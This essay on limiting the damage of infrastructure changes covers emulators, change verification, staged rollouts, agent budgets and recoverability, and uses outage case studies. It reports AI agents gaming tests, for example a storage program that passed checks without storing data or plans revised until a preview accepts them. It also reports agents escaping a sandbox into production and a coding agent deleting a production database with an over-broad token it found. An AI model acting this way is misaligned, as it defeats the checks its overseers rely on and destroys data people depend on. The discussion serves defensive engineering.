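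According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017), Microsoft designed CrystalNet to help prevent nearly 70% of the bugs that cause network downtime. Human error had caused 6% of outages, and faulty router software had caused about six times as many. This is a strong reason to emulate, because an emulator runs the faulty software itself, whereas a model such as Hoyan's describes how engineers believe a router behaves. The 70% is the share of bugs that Microsoft was targeting, not a measured reduction in outages.

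An emulator can copy a large network. In a talk to network operators, Lee (2019) described a copy of about 5,000 routers made with Microsoft's Open Network Emulator. The network's operators had to move more than 30 regions to a new design while customers kept using the network. Traditionally, engineers tried each procedure on a few devices in a laboratory, applied it to the live network, and rolled it back if it failed. The copy let them rehearse the whole procedure step by step, and they could reset the copy and use it to train other teams.

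Emulating a network takes more computing resources as the number of routers grows, since each router needs its own container or virtual machine. Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues therefore emulate only part of the network in Crescent, the emulator at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The emulation will be wrong if a change would make a router outside the emulated part behave differently, and that router's behaviour would in turn affect the routers inside. ByteDance's past incidents showed that a safe boundary is hard to identify. Crescent uses the repetitive layout of data centres to choose one, an approach that would work less well in an irregular network.

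### Stating what should change

Even when a prediction is good, someone still has to judge whether the predicted effect is acceptable. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a change on Alibaba's backbone that took four attempts and three weeks. Engineers wanted traffic from region A to region D to stop passing through region B, without moving any other traffic.

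The engineers simulated each attempt before applying it. The first had no effect because routers in region B advertised the old path with a higher preference. The second moved the traffic, but a typing error also moved some unrelated traffic. The third fixed the error, and the engineers then noticed that an old mistake in the link costs was still sending the traffic through one of region B's routers. The second attempt had the same fault, but they had missed it among 46 groups of traffic whose paths had changed.

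Such lists can contain tens of thousands of differences, and an experienced engineer can check only tens a day. Xu and colleagues built Rela to do this checking. The engineer writes down what the change should do, and Rela compares the predicted paths before and after the change.

Suppose an engineer wants to close a link *a* for repairs and move its traffic to a link *b*. If *P*(*f*) is the set of paths that a flow *f* takes before the change, and *P*′(*f*) the set it takes afterwards, every flow has to satisfy

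*P*′(*f*) = *P*(*f*) with *b* in place of *a*.

For a flow that never used *a*, the condition is *P*′(*f*) = *P*(*f*). In Rela, the engineer writes a short rule for the traffic on *a* and another requiring all other traffic to keep its paths.

Rela uses the old network as the specification for everything that should stay the same, so the length of the specification an engineer writes depends on the size of the change. To get the same guarantee by describing only the new network, an engineer would have to list all the traffic on *a*, and then all the other traffic with its exact paths. Alibaba's backbone has on the order of a thousand routers and a million groups of flows with distinct paths, and no engineer knows them all.

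The drawback is that faults in the old network also count as correct. If a route already exposes a private system, a change that keeps that route will pass the check. Rela therefore complements rules such as "nobody outside can reach this system", which apply regardless of how the network behaved before.

When Xu and colleagues ran Rela on the failed second attempt, it reported 15 violations for the traffic that should have moved and 24 for the traffic that should have stayed. This exposed both faults at once, so the third attempt would have been unnecessary. For the first attempt, however, Rela reported 17 differences that engineers had judged to be harmless or simulator errors, so the researchers had to add a rule permitting them.

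They also tested Rela on every high-risk change that Alibaba's expert committee reviewed between June 2023 and January 2024, a few dozen at most:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes whose intended effect on paths Rela could express in full | 97% |
| Changes that needed fewer than ten rules | 93% |
| Changes that needed only the rule "no path changes" | about 50% |
| Changes checked in under 20 minutes | 80% |
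| Longest check | 150 minutes |

The half of the changes that needed only "no path changes" are risky because engineers are reorganising part of the underlying network and expect traffic to be unaffected. For some of these changes, the simulation showed path changes that could have caused an outage. The times don't include the roughly 140 minutes needed to simulate the network before and after the change.

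About a quarter of the changes also had aims that Rela doesn't cover, such as altering the labels on routes. Rela also depends on the simulator, so its verdict can be wrong if the simulator models a router incorrectly. Walker (2024), one of the tool's creators, reports that Rela now checks all complex changes at a large cloud provider, but gives no figures on the outages it has prevented. *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT* (2026) extends the idea to changes that alter packets.

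The idea also suits Terraform. When an engineer reorganises a description and expects no effect, a program can check this by running the plan with an option that returns code 0 if nothing would change and 2 if something would. For other changes, the engineer or agent could first declare "one setting on one database changes, and Terraform replaces nothing", and a program could compare this with the plan. That check would have stopped the encryption change but not the deletion of the backups, because the plan for the deletion matches the declaration.

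### The Facebook outage of October 2021

A check that examines commands before they run can also fail. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance on Facebook's backbone, the network of fibre-optic cables between its data centres, someone issued a command meant to assess available capacity. The command disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked it, but a bug in the tool let it through (Facebook, 2021).

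A second automatic system made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers were in smaller facilities around the world. When a server couldn't reach the data centres, it withdrew its own route from the internet, since a lost connection usually indicates a local fault. This time all the servers lost contact and withdrew their routes, so they were still running but couldn't be reached from the internet.

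Engineers couldn't use the normal network or the emergency one, and many of their repair tools depended on DNS. They had to go to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down.

Facebook didn't disclose the command or the bug, and Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, got no further details from the company. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tool mispredicted the command's effect or predicted it correctly but failed to block the command. A wrong prediction calls for a better model of the network, while a failure to block calls for regular tests that feed the tool forbidden commands. A separate minimum on the number of working backbone links, like the one Amazon set for S3's servers, might have helped in either case, because it would not depend on analyzing the command.

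### Effects that previews miss

Rela compares the paths that traffic takes, not the amount of traffic. Suppose links *a* and *b* can each carry 100 gigabits a second and currently carry 60 and 55. If the rule requires all of *a*'s traffic to move to *b*, a change that does this satisfies the rule exactly but overloads *b* by 15 gigabits a second. Hoyan can estimate loads from recent traffic, but traffic may be heavier when the change is made. An emulator doesn't carry the traffic of millions of users, so it can't show a retry storm.

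Previews mostly show the result of a change, not the steps in between. By default, Terraform runs up to ten operations at once and doesn't undo the others if one fails, so the system can end up in a state that the plan doesn't show. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes the same problem in networks, where the hard part is often reaching a correct new configuration without breaking something on the way.

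Other people also make changes after the preview, and HashiCorp warns that these can make the real effect differ from the plan. Engineers can save a plan and apply it later, and according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, Terraform then makes only the changes in that plan. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed in the meantime. But editing a resource by hand doesn't change that record, so the plan may be out of date.

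Most previews don't cover effects on third parties. For example, if a change gives a server a new public address, a business partner whose firewall admits only the old address will lose its connection. The preview can't show the lost connection or even the new address.

Delayed effects are the hardest to find by testing a change in advance, because the test would have to last as long as the delay. For example, a one-hour test would not reveal that deleting a storage volume will break an accounting program that uses the volume only on the last day of each month.

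### Agents that revise until the preview passes

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between a test environment and the real world the model gap. They argue that it is generally impossible to prove that this gap is closed, because the proof would need a complete description of every condition that might matter. They also describe a requirement gap, the difference between what people want and what they have written down.

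Their main example is an AI agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The tests used predictable values, so the program recalculated them on request instead. Nobody had specified that the program must keep whatever users give it, because this seemed too obvious to mention.

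The same could happen with infrastructure changes. If an agent keeps revising a change until the preview accepts it, the revisions remove the harms that the preview can detect and leave the others. For example, if the agent has to cut storage costs and a rule rejects every plan that destroys a resource, a plan that sets backup retention to zero days still passes. The agent can find this plan without intending to evade the rule, by trying several ideas and keeping the one that works. Operators could limit the number of attempts, or keep one check whose results the agent never receives.

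### Do rehearsals carry over to real systems?

A digital twin simulates one particular system and keeps receiving data from it. Hoyan is close to being one, and its predictions were often wrong until Alibaba compared them with the live network and corrected the model.

Facebook rehearses failures on its real system in "storm" drills, in which engineers deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. During the 2021 outage, power use at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical equipment or overloaded caches. Engineers used what they had learned in the drills to bring services back gradually, and no further systemwide failure followed. But no drill had simulated the loss of the backbone.

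The evidence is thinner for AI agents. The tests of ARBITER and OpenKedge, for example, were small or simulated. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, which draws on 185 sources up to August 2026, finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. It also warns against combining results about network checkers with results about agents. A checker can be reliable even if nobody has tested whether an AI agent uses it well, and an agent can do well on a benchmark without any evidence that it would be safe in a live system.

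Researchers often test agents on recordings, which can't react to what an agent does. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) tested a security agent on 58 days of login records from a large network in which a team had staged an attack. The agent found 87% of the malicious events, and 91% of its alarms were correct. These figures are evidence that it can recognise an attack, but they don't show whether disconnecting a machine would stop an attacker or push the attacker onto another machine, a risk the researchers describe as major. Their system makes no change to infrastructure until a person approves it.

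A realistic copy also carries risks. HashiCorp warns that saved plans store any passwords they contain in plain text, and a copy of a production system may hold working credentials that an agent inside it could use to reach the real system. Krentsel and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped their sandbox and broke into production infrastructure.

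A company can test its previews against the real changes it makes. It could store each prediction, compare it with the state of the system an hour and a month later, and count the surprises for each type of change. If 300 changes of one type produce no surprises, the true rate is probably below 1%, by a standard statistical rule that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. An agent that makes 200 such changes a day could still cause two surprises daily. That may be acceptable for adding servers but not for replacing a production database, which no company will do often enough to measure the rate this way.

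## Does limiting the size and speed of changes make an envelope unnecessary?

A preview can pass hundreds of trials and still miss an important effect, so operators also plan for surprises. Even if nobody can describe the unsafe states, an operator can limit how much of the system one action reaches, so that a mistake damages a small part while the rest keeps running. Engineers call the part that one fault or action can damage its blast radius. Operators can limit it without predicting what a change will do, and prediction is the requirement that software meets least well.

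### Cells and shuffle sharding

A cell is an independent copy of a service that handles a fixed share of its users. With twenty equal cells, a faulty change to one reaches 5% of users. An operator can also give an agent credentials for a single cell, so that even a disastrous command affects only that cell. Cells cost money because each one needs spare capacity for its own peaks in demand.

Cloudflare (2026) uses a similar arrangement for Workers, its service for running customers' programs. Independent copies of the software serve different groups of customers, and one copy serves only customers on the free plan. Engineers release each new version to the free-plan group first and update the most critical groups more slowly.

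Cells don't stop one customer from harming the others in the same cell. Suppose a service has eight servers and each customer uses two of them. One customer keeps sending a request that crashes any server that handles it. If the servers form four fixed pairs, that customer takes down one pair, and a quarter of all customers lose service.

Shuffle sharding gives customers different combinations of servers. With eight servers and two for each customer, there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. If the operator spreads customers evenly over the pairs, only one customer in 28 (3.6%) has the same pair as a harmful customer. Another 12 pairs share one server with the harmful customer's pair, and customers on those pairs can continue on their other server if it can carry the load. The remaining 15 pairs are unaffected. With 100 servers and five for each customer, there are more than 75 million combinations.

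Shuffle sharding's advantage over fixed pairs applies to faults triggered by a customer's requests. If two of the eight servers break at random, the average loss is the same under both methods: fixed pairs have a one-in-seven chance of cutting off a quarter of customers and otherwise cut off none, while shuffle sharding always cuts off one customer in 28. Neither method helps against a bug in a program that all eight servers run.

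### Staged rollouts

For bugs of that kind, operators release a change to a few servers, wait, check the results and then continue. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a system in which each team defines the stages of a release, the measurements that indicate success or failure, and what to do if a stage fails. New software handles employees' traffic first and then traffic from a growing percentage of customers. If a stage fails, the system reverses the release automatically.

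If a faulty change breaks a share *s* of the service, and operators need a time *t* to detect and reverse it, the harm is roughly

*H* = *s* × *t*.

The expected harm per change is *H* times the probability that the change is faulty. When the share grows from stage to stage, the harm is the sum of *s* × *t* over the stages.

On 5 December 2025, a faulty setting reached Cloudflare's whole network within seconds and affected customers accounting for about 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). If all their requests failed, the harm equals seven minutes of complete outage, or 16% of a month's error budget under a 99.9% SLO. The table compares this with two staged releases of the same fault, assuming detection and reversal still take 25 minutes.

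| Release | Calculation | Equivalent complete outage |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere at once | 28% × 25 min | 7 minutes |
| 1% of servers, then a 30-minute wait | 0.28% × 25 min | 4 seconds |
| 1%, then 10%, then all, with 10-minute waits | 0.28% × 10 min + 2.8% × 10 min + 28% × 5 min | 1.7 minutes |

The waits in the last row are too short. The fault reaches every server before anyone has reversed it.

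Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day and one in 200 has a fault like this one. If every change goes everywhere at once, the service loses 210 minutes a month, nearly five times what the SLO permits. With a first stage of 1% and a 30-minute wait, it loses about two minutes. An operator could therefore use an error-prone agent without knowing in advance which of its changes are bad, which is the best argument for limiting size and speed. But about four changes would be in their first stage at any moment, so when errors rise, engineers would have to either find the faulty change or reverse all four.

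A small first stage also finds fewer faults. If only one customer in 2,000 has the setting that triggers a fault, a stage with 100 customers has about a 5% chance of including one, and a stage with 1,000 has about a 39% chance. The checks between stages mostly use error rates and response times, so a change that deletes backups can pass every stage.

Staging can help with some slow faults. Suppose a new version leaks memory and crashes each server two hours after installation, and the stages are 30 minutes apart. The first 1% of servers crash at least 30 minutes before the others, which may be enough time to remove the new version. But if an event that reaches every server at once triggers the fault, all of them fail together, no matter when each one received the change.

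### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud had a fault of this kind. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in full in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a program called Service Control that checks whether each request to Google's programming interfaces is authorised and within its quota. Each region runs its own copy of the program with its own database.

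On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The release caused no problems because no policy used the new code yet. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a policy change that contained unintended blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so the databases copied the change to every region within seconds. Every copy of Service Control then ran the new code on the blank fields and crashed repeatedly because the code had no proper error handling.

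Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, which they finished applying everywhere within 40 minutes. Some larger regions took longer to recover, one of them 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting copies overloaded the database. Engineers had to limit how fast the copies restarted.

The staged release had exposed the code to two weeks of ordinary traffic, which never included the input that would break it. Google believes it would have caught the fault before production if it had used a feature flag, which turns new code on for one region and project at a time. The company froze changes to Service Control and promised to put new code in critical programs behind flags and to spread globally copied data in steps, even where the business wants it everywhere immediately.

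### Cloudflare, November 2025

Five months later, a gradual change at Cloudflare caused a worldwide failure. Its network uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. A file lists the traits, or features, that the model uses. According to Cloudflare (2025), a database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and software sent it to every machine in the network.

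On 18 November, engineers were changing the permissions on that database one part at a time. On the updated parts, the query returned duplicate rows, which pushed the file past 200 features. The software that handles customers' traffic reserved memory for at most 200, so it crashed when it read the larger file.

Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database handled the query. If a tenth of the database had been updated, about one file in ten would have been bad, but each bad file would have reached the entire network. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC, traffic was mostly normal by 14:30, and every service had recovered by 17:06.

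The limit of 200 features resembles an envelope's limit because it applied to a measurable quantity and left a wide margin above the roughly 60 features the model normally used. But the software had no safe fallback for a file that exceeded the limit.

Cloudflare planned to extend staged releases to configuration, but hadn't finished when the December outage occurred. Engineers were enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, and they released the change gradually. An internal testing tool didn't support the larger buffer, so they used a kill switch to turn the tool off through a different system, which updates every server within seconds. Cloudflare had used the kill switch in earlier emergencies, but never on this type of rule, and it exposed a bug that had been in the code for years.

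### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers. CrowdStrike (2024) describes releasing the software itself in stages, beginning with its own machines. The company also sends small files that the software uses to detect new attack techniques. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that these files had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as the software.

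On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a file with 21 input fields to a program that expected 20. The company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* explains that the mismatch made the program read memory it should not have read, which crashed Windows. Similar updates had worked in April. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that the faulty file affected 8.5 million computers that were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. Airlines, banks and hospitals were still dealing with the consequences when the company published its first review on 24 July. In *H* = *s* × *t*, *t* runs until users' machines work again, which can be days after the operator withdraws the change.

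Cybersecurity Dive reports that CrowdStrike promised to release such files in batches and give customers more control over delivery. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) records that the company had added deployment stages and acceptance checks by 6 August 2024.

### Staging data as well as code

All three companies released code in stages but sent some data everywhere at once, and that data determined what the code did. One reason for the speed is that security companies have to react to attackers, and a protective update held at 1% of servers leaves the other 99% exposed. Cloudflare nevertheless concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

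On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented both of its outages. A new system called Snapstone now bundles configuration changes, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if the service's health declines. A machine that can't read a new bot-detection file keeps the old one or, if it has none, lets traffic through without the check. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some still do. The claim that this work would have prevented both outages is plausible, but it comes from Cloudflare itself. A fault that has no effect until an event affects many machines at once could still get through a gradual release.

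Physical separation contains physical faults. Google Cloud lists a July 2026 cooling failure that took down three services in one European zone, a separate part of a region, for about twelve and a half hours. Such incidents are weak evidence about worldwide configuration changes, which can affect machines regardless of location.

Staging every configuration file takes a lot of work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that doing so makes little sense for smaller companies because it slows their development, and that nobody notices the benefit when it works.

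### Rate limits

Operators can also limit how often changes happen. If an agent removes one server a minute and somebody notices after 20 minutes, the service has lost 20 servers, compared with two under a limit of one removal every ten minutes. Amazon slowed its capacity-removal tool for this reason after the 2017 S3 outage.

A limit on the number of actions doesn't restrict the size of each one. A single request can delete a Kubernetes namespace and everything in it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, therefore place rate limits within a series of nested barriers: a sandbox around the agent's process, then limits on files, network access, request rates and total spending. They note that tighter barriers also make the agent less capable, and they think the designer's main difficulty is finding the tightest ones that still let it do its job.

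### Budgets that accumulate

Many small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Under the Terraform scoring policy in Open Policy Agent's tutorial, an agent could avoid review by deleting three servers, one per plan. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a cumulative budget for a whole session, including work that one agent passes to another.

Each resource *r* has a score, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1. A person gives a task to a first agent, which may delegate part of it to a second, and so on. Software outside the agents records a ceiling *c* for each agent and the amount *u* already spent along the chain. If *R* is the set of resources an agent has permission to use, the agent can still reach

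*R* ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ *c* − *u*},

that is, the permitted resources whose scores fit in the remaining budget. Delegation can only shrink *R* and lower *c*, and the new agent inherits everything already spent. Muruaga proves from these rules that an agent can never reach more than the agent that delegated to it.

The paper gives example scores and a default rule that cuts the ceiling by 30% at each delegation:

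| Resource | Reach | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Email to an outside address | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and edits a shared document, which uses 0.40. It has 0.60 left, so it can no longer touch a customer's record. If it then delegates, the second agent gets a ceiling of 0.70, of which 0.40 is already used. The remaining 0.30 is enough for two calendar entries.

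The scores are the weak point. Each is 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity, and the weights are a matter of judgement. With equal weights, a customer's record would rank above an outside email instead of below it. Adding the scores causes a worse problem. Two customers' records together score 1.44, while the whole production database scores 0.88, so a budget of 1.0 would let an agent change the database but not two of the records in it. Muruaga's separate rule requiring approval for high-impact actions might catch the database change.

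Muruaga intends the scores as illustrations and expects companies to derive their own from existing risk assessments. The proof holds for any scores, including senseless ones. The operator sets each score in advance, so a volume labelled "staging" would keep its low score even if the billing system started storing invoices there.

The guarantee also covers only a single chain. If an agent starts ten others side by side, the guarantee limits their total only if the software counts all ten against one budget. Each new session starts a new record. In Muruaga's own tests, which used synthetic tasks, the software blocked 23 of 24 attack variants and let through the one that split its steps between sessions. The full scheme, of which the budget is one part, also cut the share of user tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approvals and by 13.9 points without them.

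### One model in every cell

Cells limit damage only if they fail separately. Google's regions each ran their own copy of Service Control, but every copy was the same program and failed on the same input. A fleet of agents has the same weakness if one AI model runs in every cell.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent in a given cell makes a certain mistake, *n* the number of cells, and *ρ* the correlation between any two agents' mistakes (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always err together). The average share of cells with the mistake is *p*, whatever the correlation. The variance of that share is

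*p*(1 − *p*) × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

With *p* = 1%, 100 cells and independent agents, the standard deviation is about 1%, so a tenth of the cells are very unlikely to fail together. With *ρ* = 0.5, the standard deviation is 7.07%, and even infinitely many cells would reduce it only to 7.04%, because adding cells shrinks only the second term in the brackets.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, reaches the same conclusion for financial firms. It defines expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its blast radius, by analogy with the formula banks use for loans. In the paper's model, a shared AI model exposes every firm to the same shock, and redundancy does not reduce it. Agents can also persuade one another, so separating their networks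 may not stop a compromised agent from influencing its peers. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it leaves open how to measure the real ones.

Nobody knows how large *ρ* is for infrastructure agents, and it probably varies with the task. In Davineni's experiment, the capable model's errors varied between attempts, so copies of a model don't always err together. But the small model almost always failed, and running it in more cells would have repeated the error. Agents that share instructions, documentation or an alert can also make the same mistake at the same time.

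An operator can use different models in different cells and introduce a new model version in stages, as with any other release. Different models may still share errors, since their developers often train them on similar data.

### Services that everything shares

Some services can't have fully independent cells, because their purpose is to give the same answer everywhere. A name has to lead to the right service from every cell, and revoking a stolen credential has to disable it in all of them. The DNS failures at Facebook in 2021 and Amazon in 2025 spread so far partly because many other systems relied on those DNS services to look up names.

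Login systems cause a similar problem. During Cloudflare's November outage, customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings in the dashboard, because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that had also failed. In both outages, the company's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup login routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

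Google wants Service Control to let requests through when one of its checks malfunctions. This is reasonable for a quota check, since the worst result is some excess use. An access check that did the same would let in unauthorized users. It could instead use the last valid data it received, but then a credential revoked a minute ago would still work.

Operators can stage changes to a shared service's data even when they can't divide the service. If they stage revocations too, an intruder can use a stolen credential for longer. If they exempt revocations, a mistaken command that revokes everyone's access spreads within seconds. Limits on size and speed give the least protection here, so operators have to rely more on an invariant. For example, the control plane could reject any update that leaves a database's main name without an address, or any access change that leaves no administrator able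 to log in.

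## Can the limit of what can be undone serve as the boundary?

A change that reaches only one cell can still permanently destroy that cell's data. Operators could therefore treat an action as inside the envelope if they could return to a good state afterwards, within an acceptable time and with an acceptable loss of data.

Many companies already set both limits. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest acceptable time for restoring a service. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the longest period of recent work that the company can afford to lose. If *T*(*x*) is the time that recovery from state *x* would take and *L*(*x*) the period of work it would lose, the envelope is the set of states where

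*T*(*x*) ≤ RTO and *L*(*x*) ≤ RPO.

Suppose an online shop backs up a 2-terabyte database every hour and can restore it at 200 megabytes a second. Restoring takes about 2 hours 47 minutes and loses up to an hour of orders, which meets an RTO of four hours and an RPO of one. If the database grew to 2.9 terabytes, restoring would take just over four hours, and the shop would leave the envelope without anyone having issued a bad command. Its operators could predict this months ahead. If an agent deleted every backup, the restore time and the potential data loss would both become infinite at once, so the shop would leave the envelope even though it might still meet its SLOs.

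Under Hobbs and colleagues' definitions, a service without backups is in an allowed state but not a safe one, like a car that has not yet hit a wall but can no longer stop in time.

The approach also reduces the need to know what a command is for. A platform that kept deleted volumes for a month could accept all four identical requests to delete volume vol-7f3. The old test copy and the closed account's data would disappear when the month ended, and the billing team would have until then to notice that its invoices were gone. The owner of the live database would notice immediately and restore it, though the business would stop in the meantime.

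### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is irreversible if the operator cannot restore the earlier state. Some irreversible actions are compensable, meaning that a second action can make up for the first.

| Class | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An agent raises the number of copies from three to five | Set it back to three |
| Irreversible but compensable | A billing program charges a customer twice | Refund the second charge |
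| Irreversible without compensation | An agent publishes patients' records | None |

Compensation comes from database research. In "Sagas" (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem split a long transaction into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and gave each step *T*ᵢ a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If the sequence fails after step *j*, the system runs *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁. These actions don't necessarily restore the original state, because other programs may have used the steps' results in the meantime.

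An agent should leave any step it can't undo until last. Suppose it sets up a new customer by creating a database, opening a payment account and sending a welcome email. If the payment account can't be opened, the agent can delete the empty database. But if it has already sent the email, the customer has a message about an account that doesn't exist.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply the same distinction to AI agents in *GoEx*. They argue that people can often judge an action's result more easily than the proposed command. Their system therefore lets an agent act first when a person can undo the action, and limits the agent's permissions when nobody can. For example, an agent might be allowed to read email but not send it, because a sent email can't be taken back.

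Whether an action can be undone depends on the surrounding system as much as on the action. Patil and colleagues point out that software with full access to a database can undo changes that software with limited access cannot. They also suggest that an agent's software could save a local copy of each email before deleting it, which makes the deletion reversible but takes extra storage.

### PocketOS, April 2026

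In April 2026, the hosting company Railway kept volumes recoverable for 48 hours when users deleted them through its website, but removed them immediately when users deleted them through its API.

PocketOS, a Railway customer, sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

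The agent needed a token, a string that proves the sender's identity to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also permitted every other operation. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production database and its volume backups within nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

Crane blamed Railway for keeping volume backups on the same volume as the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the PocketOS database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell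 him whether it could recover the data.

It could. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. The request had also deleted the records of the customer's own backups, so these looked unavailable on the website. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the restoration took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in.

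PocketOS was therefore in a recoverable state all along, but for more than a day nobody could tell its founder so. Another customer had made the same kind of request on 13 April, after confusing two volumes. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Operators can't use recoverability as a limit unless they know what they can recover, and the surest way to find out is to practise restoring.

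The two companies disagree about whether Railway let users limit a token's access. Crane wrote that it did not. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, the narrowest being a single environment of a single project, but concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it the broadest access.

Railway changed the programming interface within days. According to its *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026), volume deletions made through the interface now also take effect after 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups and promised to make each token's level of access clearer.

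The new safeguard covers deleting a volume but apparently not wiping it, which erases the contents and keeps the volume. On 7 May a customer replaced a database volume by accident. A reply in the support thread, *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), indicated that the 48-hour window applies to deleted volumes but not wiped ones. Railway's documentation also warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent that needs an empty volume could use either command.

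### UniSuper, May 2024

A deletion can happen without an agent, or even without anyone giving a command that day. UniSuper is an Australian pension fund that had more than 647,000 members in 2024. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) describes how Google's staff used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for the fund in early 2023. They left one parameter blank, and nobody knew that the system would then default to a fixed term of one year. It deleted the private cloud when the year ended.

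Google normally notifies a customer before carrying out a deletion the customer requested. Nobody had requested this one, so UniSuper got no notice.

UniSuper (2024), in a joint statement with Google, said that it had kept duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion removed both. Google's later account describes one private cloud covering two zones of a single region. In either case, duplication did not help, because it protects against the failure of one site but repeats a deletion in every copy.

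Recovery was possible because some backups survived the deletion. The joint statement credits copies held with another provider, and Google adds that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, also survived. Recovery was still slow because the two companies had to rebuild network settings, security settings and hundreds of virtual machines as well as restore the data. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out by "rare" Google Cloud "issues"* (2024) reported that members would begin to regain access on 9 May, with balances from 29 April. TechSpot gives 15 May as the date of full restoration.

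A preview in 2023 would have shown the danger only if it had covered the following year. The backups worked without anyone having to predict what would go wrong, although UniSuper's members still waited many days.

Google retired the tool, corrected the automatic deletion and checked every other private cloud of this type by hand.

### Moving actions back over the line

Engineers can often make an irreversible action reversible by changing the platform. Soft deletion hides data at first and erases it later, after 48 hours in Railway's case. This only helps if someone notices the mistake before the window closes. PocketOS noticed its loss within ten minutes, but if an accounting program reads a volume only on the last day of each month, a loss could go unnoticed for 31 days. Longer windows need more storage, and a legal duty to erase a customer's data limits how long they can be.

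Soft deletion can also confuse whoever uses it. In the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting a volume, seeing it still listed, concluding that the command had failed and running it again. An agent in the same position might look for a stronger command. A platform can prevent this by marking the volume as "deletion scheduled" in its reply.

A waiting period delays an action so that people have time to object, but it works only if somebody hears about the action. Railway emails a link that cancels the deletion. UniSuper had a year to object to a deletion but did not know about it.

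Some storage services let a customer lock a backup until a fixed date, and in the strictest mode no user of the account, including the operator, can delete it earlier. The lock itself can't be undone. An agent that locks the wrong hundred terabytes for ten years commits the company to ten years of storage bills, so an operator should set the locks and not give agents permission to do so.

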